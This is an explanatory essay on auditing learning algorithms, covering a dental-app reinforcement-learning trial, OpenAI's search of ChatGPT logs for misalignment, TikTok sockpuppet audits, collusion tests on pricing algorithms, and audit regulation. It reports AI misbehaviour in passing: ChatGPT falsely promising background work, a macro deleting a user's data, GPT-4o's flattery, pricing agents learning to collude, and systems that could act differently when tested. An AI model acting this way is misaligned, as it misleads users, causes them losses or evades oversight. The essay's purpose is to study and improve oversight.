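Once everyone uses a system, auditors have no comparison group, so they can't easily tell whether complaints fell because of a new policy, the season or a change elsewhere. Driverless fleets can be compared with human drivers, and some platforms keep a holdout group on an old version. Another solution is to keep some randomness in every decision, as in a dental-health trial in Los Angeles.

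### Oralytics, an algorithm that learned during its trial

Oralytics is a phone app that encourages people at risk of dental disease to brush well. *A Deployed Online Reinforcement Learning Algorithm In An Oral Health Clinical Trial* (Trella, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) describes its main trial, which ran from September 2023 to July 2024. The 79 participants each took part for 70 days, using a toothbrush with sensors. Twice a day, an algorithm decided whether to send each of them a prompt. The reward was brushing quality, minus a penalty for prompting someone so often that later prompts might lose their effect. Every Sunday, the algorithm updated its policy using data from all participants.

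The researchers could not fully validate this algorithm before the trial, but they restricted what it could learn to do by keeping the probability of a prompt within a fixed range that excluded 0 and 1. In any situation, some participants therefore received a prompt and similar ones did not, which provided a comparison group for every decision. The comparison measures the effect of a prompt but not of the whole programme, since everyone had the toothbrush and the app.

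The researchers sorted possible failures into three levels before the trial.

| Level | What the failure threatens | Example | Planned response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red | Participants, or the scientific value of the data | Far too many or too few prompts | Email to the engineers, immediate repair |
| Yellow | The algorithm's ability to learn or personalise | Sensor data do not arrive | Email to the engineers, less urgent repair |
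| Green | Later analysis, if nobody documents the problem | A request to the algorithm's software fails | Record for the analysis |

Yellow failures could wait because the system had three *fallbacks*, simple procedures that replace the algorithm when something breaks. Every morning it produced a schedule of prompts for the next 70 days, so a phone that received no update could follow its last schedule. If the system couldn't build a schedule from the policy, it sent prompts at random with probability 0.5. If new data were missing or malformed, it stored them but did not learn from them.

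The trial needed all three. Trella and colleagues list seven incidents. The algorithm's software twice went down for two days, affecting 23 participants in November and 24 in January, and their phones used stored schedules instead. The software could not read its own database three times, and it could not obtain one participant's app data twice. An automatic alarm led the engineers to one cause of missing data. As more people joined, the software exceeded a limit on requests per minute and received empty replies.

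Clinic staff found a different fault when they noticed on a dashboard that few participants had any prompts scheduled. The algorithm was working, but the program that collected its schedules had stopped waiting too early and sent blank schedules to some phones. Trella and colleagues classed this as green, perhaps because the fault lay outside the algorithm. For a participant who received no prompts, it looks closer to red. Another engineering fault caused the system to save the data of 7 of the 79 participants incorrectly, which made the data unusable. A fallback that keeps prompts going can't recover data lost this way.

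After the trial, the researchers checked whether the algorithm had learned anything. They built a simulation from the data of the other 72 participants and examined 16 situations. For each situation, they removed any effect of prompts from the simulation and reran the trial 500 times to see what the algorithm would appear to learn by chance. In the evening, for people who had brushed poorly, received few prompts and not opened the app the day before, the algorithm's estimate of the benefit of prompts rose more than chance would explain. In the morning, for similar people who had received more prompts, the estimate also rose, but the simulations without any effect produced a similar rise. Someone who looked only at the algorithm's estimates would have taken both rises as evidence of learning. The check depends on how well the simulation represents the participants, and it does not show whether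 their brushing improved overall.

### Searching conversations for faults nobody listed

The Oralytics team could list most failures in advance because its algorithm had only two actions, but a chatbot can fail in far more ways. *Discovering unknown AI misalignments in real-world usage* (Sheahan, 2026) describes how OpenAI searched past ChatGPT conversations for misbehaviour that had not been listed in advance, using only conversations from users whose settings allowed it. A language model first flagged conversations in which the user's mood worsened. It then assessed whether ChatGPT had done something wrong that might explain the change, quoted the evidence and rated the severity from 0 to 7. Finally, language models grouped the cases into themes.

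One user asked ChatGPT for a spreadsheet macro to delete selected data but didn't specify whether it should delete whole rows. ChatGPT wrote code that deleted entire rows and didn't suggest a backup. A review of the request and the code might not have found a problem, but the user then reported losing all their data. In another case, ChatGPT replied that it would work in the background, and the user waited for hours before it replied that it could not do the work. One user objected after eight consecutive replies ended with the same offer of further help, a fault that a reviewer could not see by reading only one reply.

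Conversations in which the mood worsened were about twice as likely to violate OpenAI's published rules for its models. They are therefore a good place to look for violations, but most violations may be elsewhere. If the mood worsens in 10% of conversations and these are twice as likely as the others to contain a violation, they make up only 18% of all conversations with violations. Looking for worsening moods is also poorly suited to finding a fault like GPT-4o's flattery, which many users enjoyed.

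Sheahan found that newer models were better judges, with GPT-5 ahead of o3 and o3 ahead of o1. The test set contained a higher share of problems than real traffic does, which makes false alarms look less important. If a judge catches 90% of bad conversations and wrongly flags 1% of good ones, 99% of its flags are correct when half the conversations are bad, but only 8% are correct when one in a thousand is bad. The judges also detected known differences between models, such as GPT-5 being less colloquial than GPT-4o. This is a useful check, but it is not evidence that the judges find most unknown faults.

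OpenAI does not use the users' mood as a training target in this work, so it can still serve as an oversight metric.

### Automated accounts on TikTok

Outsiders can't search a company's records like this, but they can open accounts to test its system. *Algorithmic Audit of Personalisation Drift in Polarising Topics on TikTok* (Pecher, Tuna and colleagues, 2026) used 68 automated accounts, known as *sockpuppets*, to test whether TikTok's recommender moves people towards divisive subjects, or towards one side of them. The accounts posed as Americans aged 18 to 24.

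The assigned topics were flat-earth theories, vaccination, climate change and US politics, with cooking as a neutral comparison. Each account first searched for its topic and watched, liked and bookmarked 25 matching videos. After a day's wait, it spent about an hour a day on TikTok's recommendation feed. GPT-4.1 used each video's description and audio transcript to classify whether it matched the account's interests. The account watched, liked and bookmarked matching videos and skipped the rest after a second or two.

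One group of 32 accounts started with both cooking and a divisive topic, and a second group of 32 started with only the divisive topic. In each group, four accounts took each side of each topic. All 64 accounts responded to cooking videos in the feed and ran for 15 days in September 2025. A third group of four accounts responded to both sides of US politics and ran for nine days in January 2026.

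The researchers divided the feed into half-hour periods and measured three kinds of drift:

- *Preference-aligned drift* is a change in the share of videos that match any of the account's interests.
- *Polarisation-topic drift* is a change in the balance between the divisive topic and cooking, on a scale from −1 (all cooking) to 1 (all divisive).
- *Polarisation-stance drift* is a change in the balance between the two sides of a topic, on a similar scale.

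In the group that started with both interests, about 70% of the feed soon matched them, but nearly all the matching videos were about cooking. Repeating the search for the divisive topic after three days made little difference. The table shows the results for accounts that started with only the divisive topic.

| Topic | Videos on the topic, all eight accounts | Development of the feed |
|---|---|---|
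| Climate change | 6 | Cooking took over |
| Vaccination | 126 | Cooking took over towards the end |
| Flat earth | 735 | Cooking led after five days |
| US politics | 5,117 | Politics stayed ahead, with cooking at about 25% |

Pecher and colleagues describe the first three results as a neutralising effect. But these accounts liked every cooking video they were shown. If a new feed contains ten cooking videos for each one about climate change, an account will send ten signals of interest in cooking for every signal about the climate, and ordinary personalisation could then produce these results. A further group of accounts that ignored cooking videos would have separated this explanation from deliberate suppression. Pecher and colleagues reply that popularity can't be the whole reason, because leading hashtags on vaccination and US politics have similar numbers of uses. But hashtag counts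 don't measure how often a video reaches a new account, so the question remains open.

The labels add some uncertainty because GPT-4.1 classified topics correctly for 95% to 98% of test videos, and its errors were false positives. If the vaccination accounts saw 10,000 videos in total, a false-positive rate of 1% would account for 100 of the 126.

Accounts that took one side of US politics mostly saw that side, with no drift over time. The four accounts that liked both sides mostly saw videos opposed to right-wing politics, and the balance moved from about −0.7 to −0.8. If the scale is linear, the share of such videos rose from 85% to 90%. Earlier studies had found a push towards right-leaning content, and Pecher and colleagues suggest that political events during their audit may have influenced the result. They report a $p$-value of about $2\times10^{-22}$ for the preference, but repeated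 observations of four accounts are not independent. A sign test that counts each account once could not give a $p$-value below 0.125, even if all four leaned the same way.

### How far automated accounts represent people

Automated accounts are useful because the researcher controls everything they do. Two accounts can differ in a single trait, so a consistent difference between their feeds is good evidence that the trait affects what the system recommends. *Rabble-Rousers in the New King's Court* (2025) also points out that, with automated accounts, users' own activity does not obscure the recommender's baseline behaviour.

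That control also makes the accounts unlike people. Pecher and colleagues' accounts never lost interest in a topic or changed their minds, so the audit could show how a feed adapts to a user with constant interests, but not how users adapt in return. *The DSA's Blind Spot* (2026), an audit of advertising to minors on TikTok, notes that real adolescents have several overlapping interests and that a platform may treat new accounts differently from established ones. *Revisiting Algorithmic Audits of TikTok* (2025) repeated earlier audits after three years and found that the situation had changed significantly. Data obtained from TikTok also suggested that the recommender sometimes ignored explicit actions, and following someone through the website did not seem to work even for ordinary accounts. Pecher and colleagues also used the website, so some of their accounts' signals may not have registered.

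The main alternative to automated accounts is to ask real users for their data. *AutoLike* (2025) describes a dataset from 347 TikTok users in which 30% to 50% of the content was personalised, with likes and follows having the most influence. Such data show what people received, but volunteers may not be typical users, and researchers did not assign their behaviour at random. Researchers could combine the methods by basing automated accounts on donated histories and varying one trait at a time. Without that link to real users, an audit with automated accounts can support a claim that a particular experience is possible, but not a claim about how many people have it.

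### Testing for collusion with transaction records

An auditor with a company's transaction records can test a more precise claim. Online shops, landlords and petrol stations use algorithms to set prices, and *Misspecified Estimate-then-Optimize Leads to Supra-Competitive Prices* (2026) cites growing evidence that these algorithms can raise prices in practice. In simulations, reinforcement-learning sellers have learned to keep prices above the competitive level without being told to and without communicating. Hartline (2026), in *The Economics of No-Regret Learning Algorithms*, notes that searching their source code would reveal no intent to collude.

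Hartline, Long and Zhang (2024), in *Regulation of Algorithmic Collusion*, replace the question of whether an algorithm intended to collude with a condition that auditors can test using data. A competitive seller charges the price that earns it the most, given demand and its rivals' current prices. If the records show that a seller regularly charged 10 when 8 would have earned more, it was not competing effectively, either because it was keeping its price high or because it was optimising badly.

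The measure is *calibrated regret*. For each price the seller charged, the auditor finds the most profitable single replacement for all the occasions on which the seller charged it, then adds up the gains:

$$R(c)=\sum_{p}\max_{q}\frac1T\sum_{t:\,p_t=p}\left[(q-c)\,x_t(q)-(p-c)\,x_t(p)\right].$$

Here $T$ is the number of rounds, $c$ is the cost of one unit, $p_t$ is the price charged in round $t$, and $x_t(q)$ is the number of units the seller would have sold in round $t$ at price $q$, with rivals' prices unchanged.

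A made-up shop charged 10 on 60 busy days and 6 on 40 quiet ones. The table shows its daily sales and profits at three possible prices.

| Days | Price | Units sold | Profit if a unit costs 2 | Profit if a unit costs 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Busy | 6 | 17 | 68 | 51 |
| Busy | 8 | 14 | 84 | 70 |
| Busy | 10 (charged) | 10 | 80 | 70 |
| Quiet | 6 (charged) | 12 | 48 | 36 |
| Quiet | 8 | 6 | 36 | 30 |
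| Quiet | 10 | 2 | 16 | 14 |

If a unit costs 2, replacing every 10 with an 8 would have earned 4 more on each busy day, and no replacement would have helped on quiet days. The calibrated regret is $0.6\times4+0.4\times0=2.4$ a day.

A simpler measure that compares the shop's profit with that of the best single price would not detect this. Charging 8 every day would have gained 4 on busy days but lost 12 on quiet ones, leaving the shop 2.4 a day worse off, and the other single prices would have done even worse. Considering each charged price separately accounts for what the shop evidently knew about demand. It also allows sellers to respond to the same information, so hotels that all raise prices on busy days can have zero calibrated regret.

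### The statistical test

Real records contain sales only at the price charged, so the auditor has to estimate the rest of the table. Hartline and colleagues require the pricing algorithm to choose prices partly at random and to log the probability $\pi_t(p)$ of each price. The estimate of $x_t(p)$ is the observed sales divided by $\pi_t(p)$ if the seller charged $p$ in round $t$, and zero otherwise. A sale at a price that had a 5% chance of being chosen therefore counts as 20 sales. This method is importance sampling with a horizon of one.

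The auditor adds a margin of error to the estimated regret and passes the seller if the total is no more than $2r$, where $r$ is the target level. The margin grows when the seller rarely tries some prices, so a seller can't pass by withholding information. With $k$ possible prices up to a maximum $\bar p$, at least a probability $\underline\pi$ of each, and an error probability of $\alpha$, the guarantee requires

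$$T\ge2\ln\frac{2k^2}{\alpha}\left(\frac{k\bar p}{r}\right)^2\left(\frac{1}{\underline\pi}+1\right)^2$$

rounds. With three prices, a maximum of 1, a target of 0.05 and $\alpha=0.05$, the seller needs about 5 million rounds if it tries every price at least 10% of the time, and about 430 million at 1%. Trying prices more often reduces the number of rounds but can itself raise regret, by up to $k\underline\pi$. At 10% that could be 0.3, six times the target, compared with 0.03 at 1%. These are worst-case figures, but they explain why the method suits online markets with enormous numbers of sales.

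*Regulation of Algorithmic Collusion, Refined* (Hartline, Wang and Zhang, 2025) removed the requirement to try every price. Where data are missing, the auditor assumes the sales figure least favourable to the seller that is consistent with the rule that raising a price never increases sales. If the shop had tried 6 and 10 on busy days but never 8, the auditor would assume that it could sell 17 units at 8, the same number as at 6. The apparent gain from switching would be 22 instead of 4. A competitive seller that experiments too little can therefore still fail the audit.

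### Why a pass depends on the costs

The auditor usually doesn't know the seller's costs, so the test uses whichever cost in a permitted range makes the regret smallest. In the example, the regret is zero at a cost of 3, because prices of 8 and 10 then earn the same profit on busy days. A shop with a true cost of 2 would pass if the auditor's range included 3.

A seller charging above competitive prices can pass an audit without lying about its costs if the auditor allows for a range of possible costs. Hartline and colleagues simulated two sellers with costs of 0.1 and 0.2, each using a simple reinforcement-learning algorithm given its correct cost. In most runs the sellers settled on prices of 0.60 and 0.65, above the competitive 0.50 and 0.55. The first seller's estimated regret was about 0.012 at its true cost, but only 0.003 at an assumed cost of 0.3. With a threshold of 0.006, this seller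 would fail if the auditor knew its cost and pass if the permitted range included 0.3. Auditors therefore need evidence about costs from outside the price data. Hartline and colleagues suggest investigating which costs are reasonable in the market and requiring outside suppliers of pricing software to log the costs that sellers enter.

Even with correct costs, one seller passing the test does not guarantee competitive prices, because a rival can sometimes exploit a seller with low regret to raise prices for both. Hartline and colleagues point out that the rival would then fail the test, so a regulator has to audit every seller. Xu, Wu and colleagues (2026) warn in *Collusion with Competitive Marginals* that examining each seller's records separately may still miss some coordination between sellers.

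A pass also applies only to the period covered by the records. A seller who tosses a coin to choose between a collusive algorithm and a competitive one passes if the competitive one runs. Hartline and colleagues leave open how to turn the test into a continuous check without a fixed number of rounds. If a regulator repeated the test every month with a 5% error rate each time, and the errors were independent, the chance of wrongly failing a competitive seller at least once in a year would be up to 46%.

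## Who audits, with what access and under which rules

The conclusions an auditor can reach depend on its access to data, which companies and lawmakers usually settle before the audit starts. A regulator can test a shop's prices for collusion only if the shop has to hand over its logs. The researchers who audited TikTok had no right to its logs, so they opened accounts and recorded what the app showed them.

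### What each kind of access supports

An auditor with *black-box* access can only send inputs to a system and read its outputs. An auditor with *white-box* access can also inspect everything inside the system, including the weights (the numbers that training adjusts), and can train it further. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) adds *outside-the-box* access, which covers source code, training data, deployment details and the developer's own test results. The table divides access more finely and matches it to the five kinds of audit claim.

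| Access | What the auditor can do | Claims it supports |
|---|---|---|
| Outputs only | Try chosen inputs | Existence claims, and rates and bounds for the auditor's own tests |
| Logs of use | Count failures among real users, estimate the results of similar policies | Rates and bounds in actual use, and effect claims if there was a comparison group |
| Reward and training records | See what training encouraged and which tests it included | Hypotheses about the objective, and better-aimed searches for failures |
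| Model internals | Run stronger attacks, retrain copies, study internal activity | More existence claims, and limited evidence about the objective |
| Staff | Ask what the documents omit and which version is live | None alone, but answers can expose false assumptions behind any claim |

*From Transparency to Accountability and Back*, a 2024 discussion of access and evidence, treats black-box access as the minimum because it gives concrete evidence about the specific system under audit. A system that can recognise a test could behave differently outside it, so the paper goes too far in describing the results as guaranteed to match the system's behaviour in practice. Casper and colleagues add that a developer who knows the tests can correct the system's outputs on them without fixing the underlying flaw.

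White-box access mainly helps auditors search for failures. With outputs alone, an auditor has to guess which inputs might cause trouble. *Gradients* show how each small change to an input would change the output, so a program can use them to move step by step towards a failure. Finding no failures is also more informative when the search is stronger. White-box access helps less with claims about the system's objective, and tools that used internal activity gave mixed results in the AuditBench experiments. Access to the policy helps even less with claims about the system's effects, because testing them may require the company to keep some users on the old version for comparison.

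Companies have reasons to limit access. In *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) say that even the probabilities a model assigns to its outputs can reveal details of its design, and that a malicious evaluator could use a version of the model that doesn't refuse requests to plan a cyberattack. But Casper and colleagues describe an arrangement in which auditors can run any procedure on the weights but cannot copy them. Charnock and colleagues also suggest safeguards from other industries, such as temporary accounts and on-site reading rooms.

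### Too little time, too narrow a scope

Short access periods also limit the evidence auditors can gather. Charnock and colleagues found that evaluators' time with a model ranged from none before release to more than 20 working days. Apollo Research and the UK AI Security Institute had less than a week with Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 2025. Suppose a long task takes eight hours to run and an auditor can do 20 runs at once. Five days of continuous testing would allow 300 runs, and if none failed, the auditor could put an upper bound of about 1% on the failure rate. Twenty days would allow 1,200 runs and lower that bound to about 0.25%.

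An auditor can also assess one system correctly and still draw the wrong conclusion about the company, which Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) call an *abstraction error* in *Frontier AI Auditing*. For example, a company's main chatbot may be well controlled while an internal tool with wider permissions is not. A new tool or a looser filter can also change a system's behaviour even when its weights stay the same. Brundage and colleagues therefore want auditors to examine the whole company, including its computing hardware and how it makes decisions.

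Because systems change often, an accurate audit finding can become misleading within days or weeks. Brundage and colleagues propose that each finding state the conditions under which it holds and lapse automatically when one of them fails. For a retrained policy, one condition could be a limit on how often its actions differ from the audited version's.

They also define four *AI Assurance Levels*, which differ in how much the auditor takes on trust. They consider the lowest level the peak of current practice and recommend it as a baseline for all developers of the most capable models. At the highest level, an auditor could rule out significant deception by the company. The top two levels are not yet feasible, so even the best current audits rely partly on the company's honesty.

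### Who chooses, pays and publishes

AI developers carry out most published evaluations of leading models themselves. *Who Funds Frontier AI Evaluations?* counted 519 evaluations in 75 public system cards (the reports that developers publish with their models), 68% of which were internal. Few outside evaluators appeared, the same ones worked for several developers, and some received money from companies whose models they helped to evaluate.

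Even when the auditors it pays are honest, a company that controls publication can choose which results to release. Suppose an auditor would find a serious fault 60% of the time, so that a faulty system has a 40% chance of a favourable report. If the company can secretly hire three such auditors and publish only a favourable report, its chance of getting at least one rises to 78%, assuming the auditors' errors are independent. Brundage and colleagues want standard terms of engagement that prevent this practice, disclosure of financial ties, and waiting periods for people who move between developers and auditors. They also recommend finding ways to pay auditors that make them less dependent on the companies they examine.

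An auditor's independence also depends on its earlier work for the company. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, gives the example of a firm that helps to design a company's safety controls and then assesses them. Desai runs a firm that sells AI audits and might gain business from stricter requirements, but a firm that assesses controls it helped to design does have a conflict of interest.

Even an independent auditor may depend on evidence that the company chose to collect. *Notes on axes of variation in third party risk assessment*, an essay on the LessWrong forum, distinguishes producing facts, for instance by trying to break into a network, from judging whether the facts support a company's conclusions. The author expects outsiders to produce only a small part of the relevant facts. An auditor who judges the rest needs the right to demand missing tests, because even a careful review of the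 company's evidence can miss what the company did not measure.

### The EU's AI Act

The EU's AI Act classifies certain uses of AI as *high-risk*, including hiring, credit scoring and safety functions in some regulated products. The provider must complete a *conformity assessment* before putting such a system on the market. This assessment checks the system against requirements such as those for risk management, record-keeping and human oversight. Providers carry out the assessment themselves for most of the uses listed in the Act. Outside bodies take part mainly for some biometric systems and for products whose own safety rules require them.

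The Digital Omnibus, which amended the Act in July 2026, postponed the high-risk duties to 2 December 2027 for the listed uses and 2 August 2028 for regulated products. Systems on the market before the applicable date are generally exempt until their design changes significantly.

A substantial modification requires a new assessment, but changes to a system that keeps learning do not count as substantial if the provider specified them in advance and documented them for the original assessment. The provider must also reduce the risk of feedback loops in which biased outputs affect the system's later inputs. This rule covers behavioural feedback, but it covers exogenous feedback only when the effects return as inputs. It would not cover a recommender's influence on people whose reactions the recommender never observes.

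After release, the provider must follow a written plan for collecting and analysing data on the system's performance. It must also report serious incidents to the authorities, normally within 15 days of learning of them.

Separate duties apply to the most capable general-purpose models. Companies that sign the EU's Code of Practice for these models agree to give outside evaluators "appropriate" access, but the Code does not define what this means in practice. Charnock and colleagues suggest three levels of access. Black-box access with minimal information might suit a minor update, partial access to internals might suit a large jump in capability, and full access might suit a release decision that depends on the evaluation.

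### Yearly audits of very large platforms

The EU's Digital Services Act covers the recommender systems of platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. Each platform must pay for an independent audit at least once a year. The platform chooses the auditor, but the auditor must not have sold it related non-audit services in the previous 12 months, and the fee can't depend on the result. The platform must give the auditor access to relevant data and premises and answer the auditor's questions. The auditor therefore has access to far more information than researchers who study the platform through automated accounts.

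The audit ends in a positive opinion, a positive opinion with comments, or a negative opinion. In the last two cases, the platform has a month to adopt a report on how it will carry out the auditor's recommendations, or to justify not carrying them out. The platform must publish the audit report within three months of receiving it, though it can remove confidential information.

These audits test whether a platform has met its legal duties, such as assessing and reducing risks to public debate or to minors. The law sets no acceptable rate of polarising recommendations, so an auditor can confirm that a platform assessed its effect on polarisation without establishing how large that effect is. Approved researchers can request internal data to study these risks, which gives outsiders another way to gather evidence about a platform's effects.

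The law requires the platform to assess risks every year and before introducing features likely to have a critical impact, but it does not require approval for each version of a recommender. A recommender that retrains every day could have 365 policies between two annual audits, so an auditor has to judge both the current policy and the procedure that produces and checks each new one.

### Medical devices that change after approval

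In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) reviews many medical devices before sale. Since a December 2022 change in the law, it can also approve a *predetermined change control plan*, in which the manufacturer describes the changes it intends to make, how it will develop and test them, and their likely benefits and risks. The manufacturer can then make those changes without a new application. The FDA's guidance covers changes that software makes automatically as well as those that engineers make.

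A plan for updating a sepsis policy might allow retraining on new records from adult patients with the same 25 combinations of doses, but not extending the policy to children. Each new version must pass a test, which is harder to arrange for a treatment policy than for most AI devices the FDA has authorised. Most of those devices analyse medical images, so a manufacturer can check a new version against known answers. Testing a treatment policy would require a trial or an estimate from old records.

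The American plans and the EU's exemption for planned changes both move part of the audit from the policy to the rule for updating it. If that rule allows each version to be up to one percentage point less accurate than its predecessor, ten successive versions could each pass, and the last could be ten points less accurate than the system regulators assessed. Comparing each version with the original would prevent this, provided the test data still represent current patients.

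None of these three sets of rules would normally require an outside audit of a small online shop's pricing algorithm.

### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed a two-page voluntary accord. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) summarises the accord's four layers of control. Companies are to monitor their models' capabilities and alignment during training and use, have an internal team check that monitoring, engage an independent external auditor or evaluator, and have an independent board committee oversee the results.

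The companies later agreed on the dates listed in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026). They are to form the internal team, hire the auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls by 31 December 2026. By 31 January 2027, they are to have minimum internal standards for those controls and aim to hold a board committee meeting. The auditor may therefore be hired a month before the standards are in place, and there is no deadline for finishing the audit.

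The accord's wording also limits the audit. According to the Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety*, which quotes the text, auditors are to assess whether the controls, monitoring and detection "are operating as intended". Controls can operate as intended and still be the wrong ones, as with OpenAI's launch tests for GPT-4o, which did not cover flattery. The accord names cybersecurity, biosecurity, chemical threats and unintended hacking as areas to monitor, but not effects on users such as emotional dependence. Brundage and colleagues found that companies' policies only partly covered such social effects, and that California's and New York's laws on advanced AI did not cover them.

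Desai notes that the accord does not define a qualified auditor, independence or a conflict of interest, so two companies could meet the same commitment with very different audits. The auditors report to the company's board committee, and the four layers do not include publication. Trump called the accord "morally binding", but Duball reports in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* that the signatories announced no means of enforcing it. The text leaves open the possibility of making the measures law later.

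### What companies do with findings

An audit reduces risk only if someone acts on it. The Belfer Center's *Do Third-Party Frontier AI Evaluations Matter?*, published in November 2026, examined 449 evaluation reports from government institutes, universities and evaluation organisations. The reports contained 1,120 findings about leading AI models, and the researchers classified 211 of these as evidence of a credible safety hazard in an identifiable model or company. They then looked for public responses to the 179 findings that met their criteria for significant risk.

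In 154 cases (86%), they found no specific and proportionate response, such as a change to the model or a new safeguard that the company publicly linked to the finding. Governments and other policymakers had taken up 40 of the 211 findings, but only one case involved binding action.

These figures do not show that companies ignored 86% of the findings. The count depends on the researchers' judgement of what was significant and proportionate, and a company may have fixed a fault without announcing it, or announced the fix without crediting the evaluator. But customers and regulators can't verify an unannounced repair, and a later auditor may not know to test it. A rule like the Digital Services Act's, which requires a written response, would at least let researchers distinguish a repair from a refusal.

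### The dispute over mandatory audits

Brundage and colleagues argue that publishing more information can't replace outside audits, because many important details are legitimately confidential and take expertise to interpret. Current assessments are voluntary, involve only a few developers and depend on their goodwill. The paper recommends incentives, such as audit requirements in government purchasing, and a body that can withdraw auditors' accreditation, but it does not demand a universal legal mandate. Alex Pascal of Harvard's Berkman Klein Center, whom Duball quotes, goes further and considers legal liability and regulation necessary to reduce the risks.

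Developers describe a more limited role for outside assessments. The Frontier Model Forum (2025), an industry body, presents them as a complement to internal assessments "where appropriate". OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) calls them critical to safety and describes them as additional evidence for claims about capabilities and safeguards. Much of the disagreement is therefore about who decides when an audit is necessary.

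One objection to mandatory audits is that the science is too immature. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026) favours outside assessment in principle but says that evaluations that measure what they are meant to are notoriously difficult to build. It also finds little agreement on the main risks. A law could make a bad test permanent. If a law in April 2025 had required developers to pass OpenAI's launch tests, the flattering version of GPT-4o could have been certified and released.

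This is a good argument against certifying a system as safe or aligned, but a much weaker one against narrower audits. An auditor can already check whether a company ran the tests it reported, whether it tested the version it released, and whether the number of trials supports the stated bound. These checks would not have caught the flattery, but they would make it harder to hide a failed test.

A different worry is that passing an audit protects the company more than the public. *Why AI evaluation regimes are bad*, an essay by a writer associated with the campaign group ControlAI, argues that evaluations shift the burden of proof away from AI companies and that evaluators are less independent than they claim. If evaluators have to show that a system is dangerous, a search that finds nothing can look like permission to proceed, even if they had only a week and no access to the training records.

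Whether an audit shifts the burden of proof depends on what happens when the evidence is inconclusive. A manufacturer whose device needs FDA approval can't sell it until the evidence satisfies the agency. Under the White House accord, a company can release a model whatever the auditor finds. A law requiring the same audit would not change this unless it also specified who could delay a release. However, a weak test could then hold back a useful system. Expensive audits could also exclude small developers, which is why Desai wants the requirements to match the risk.
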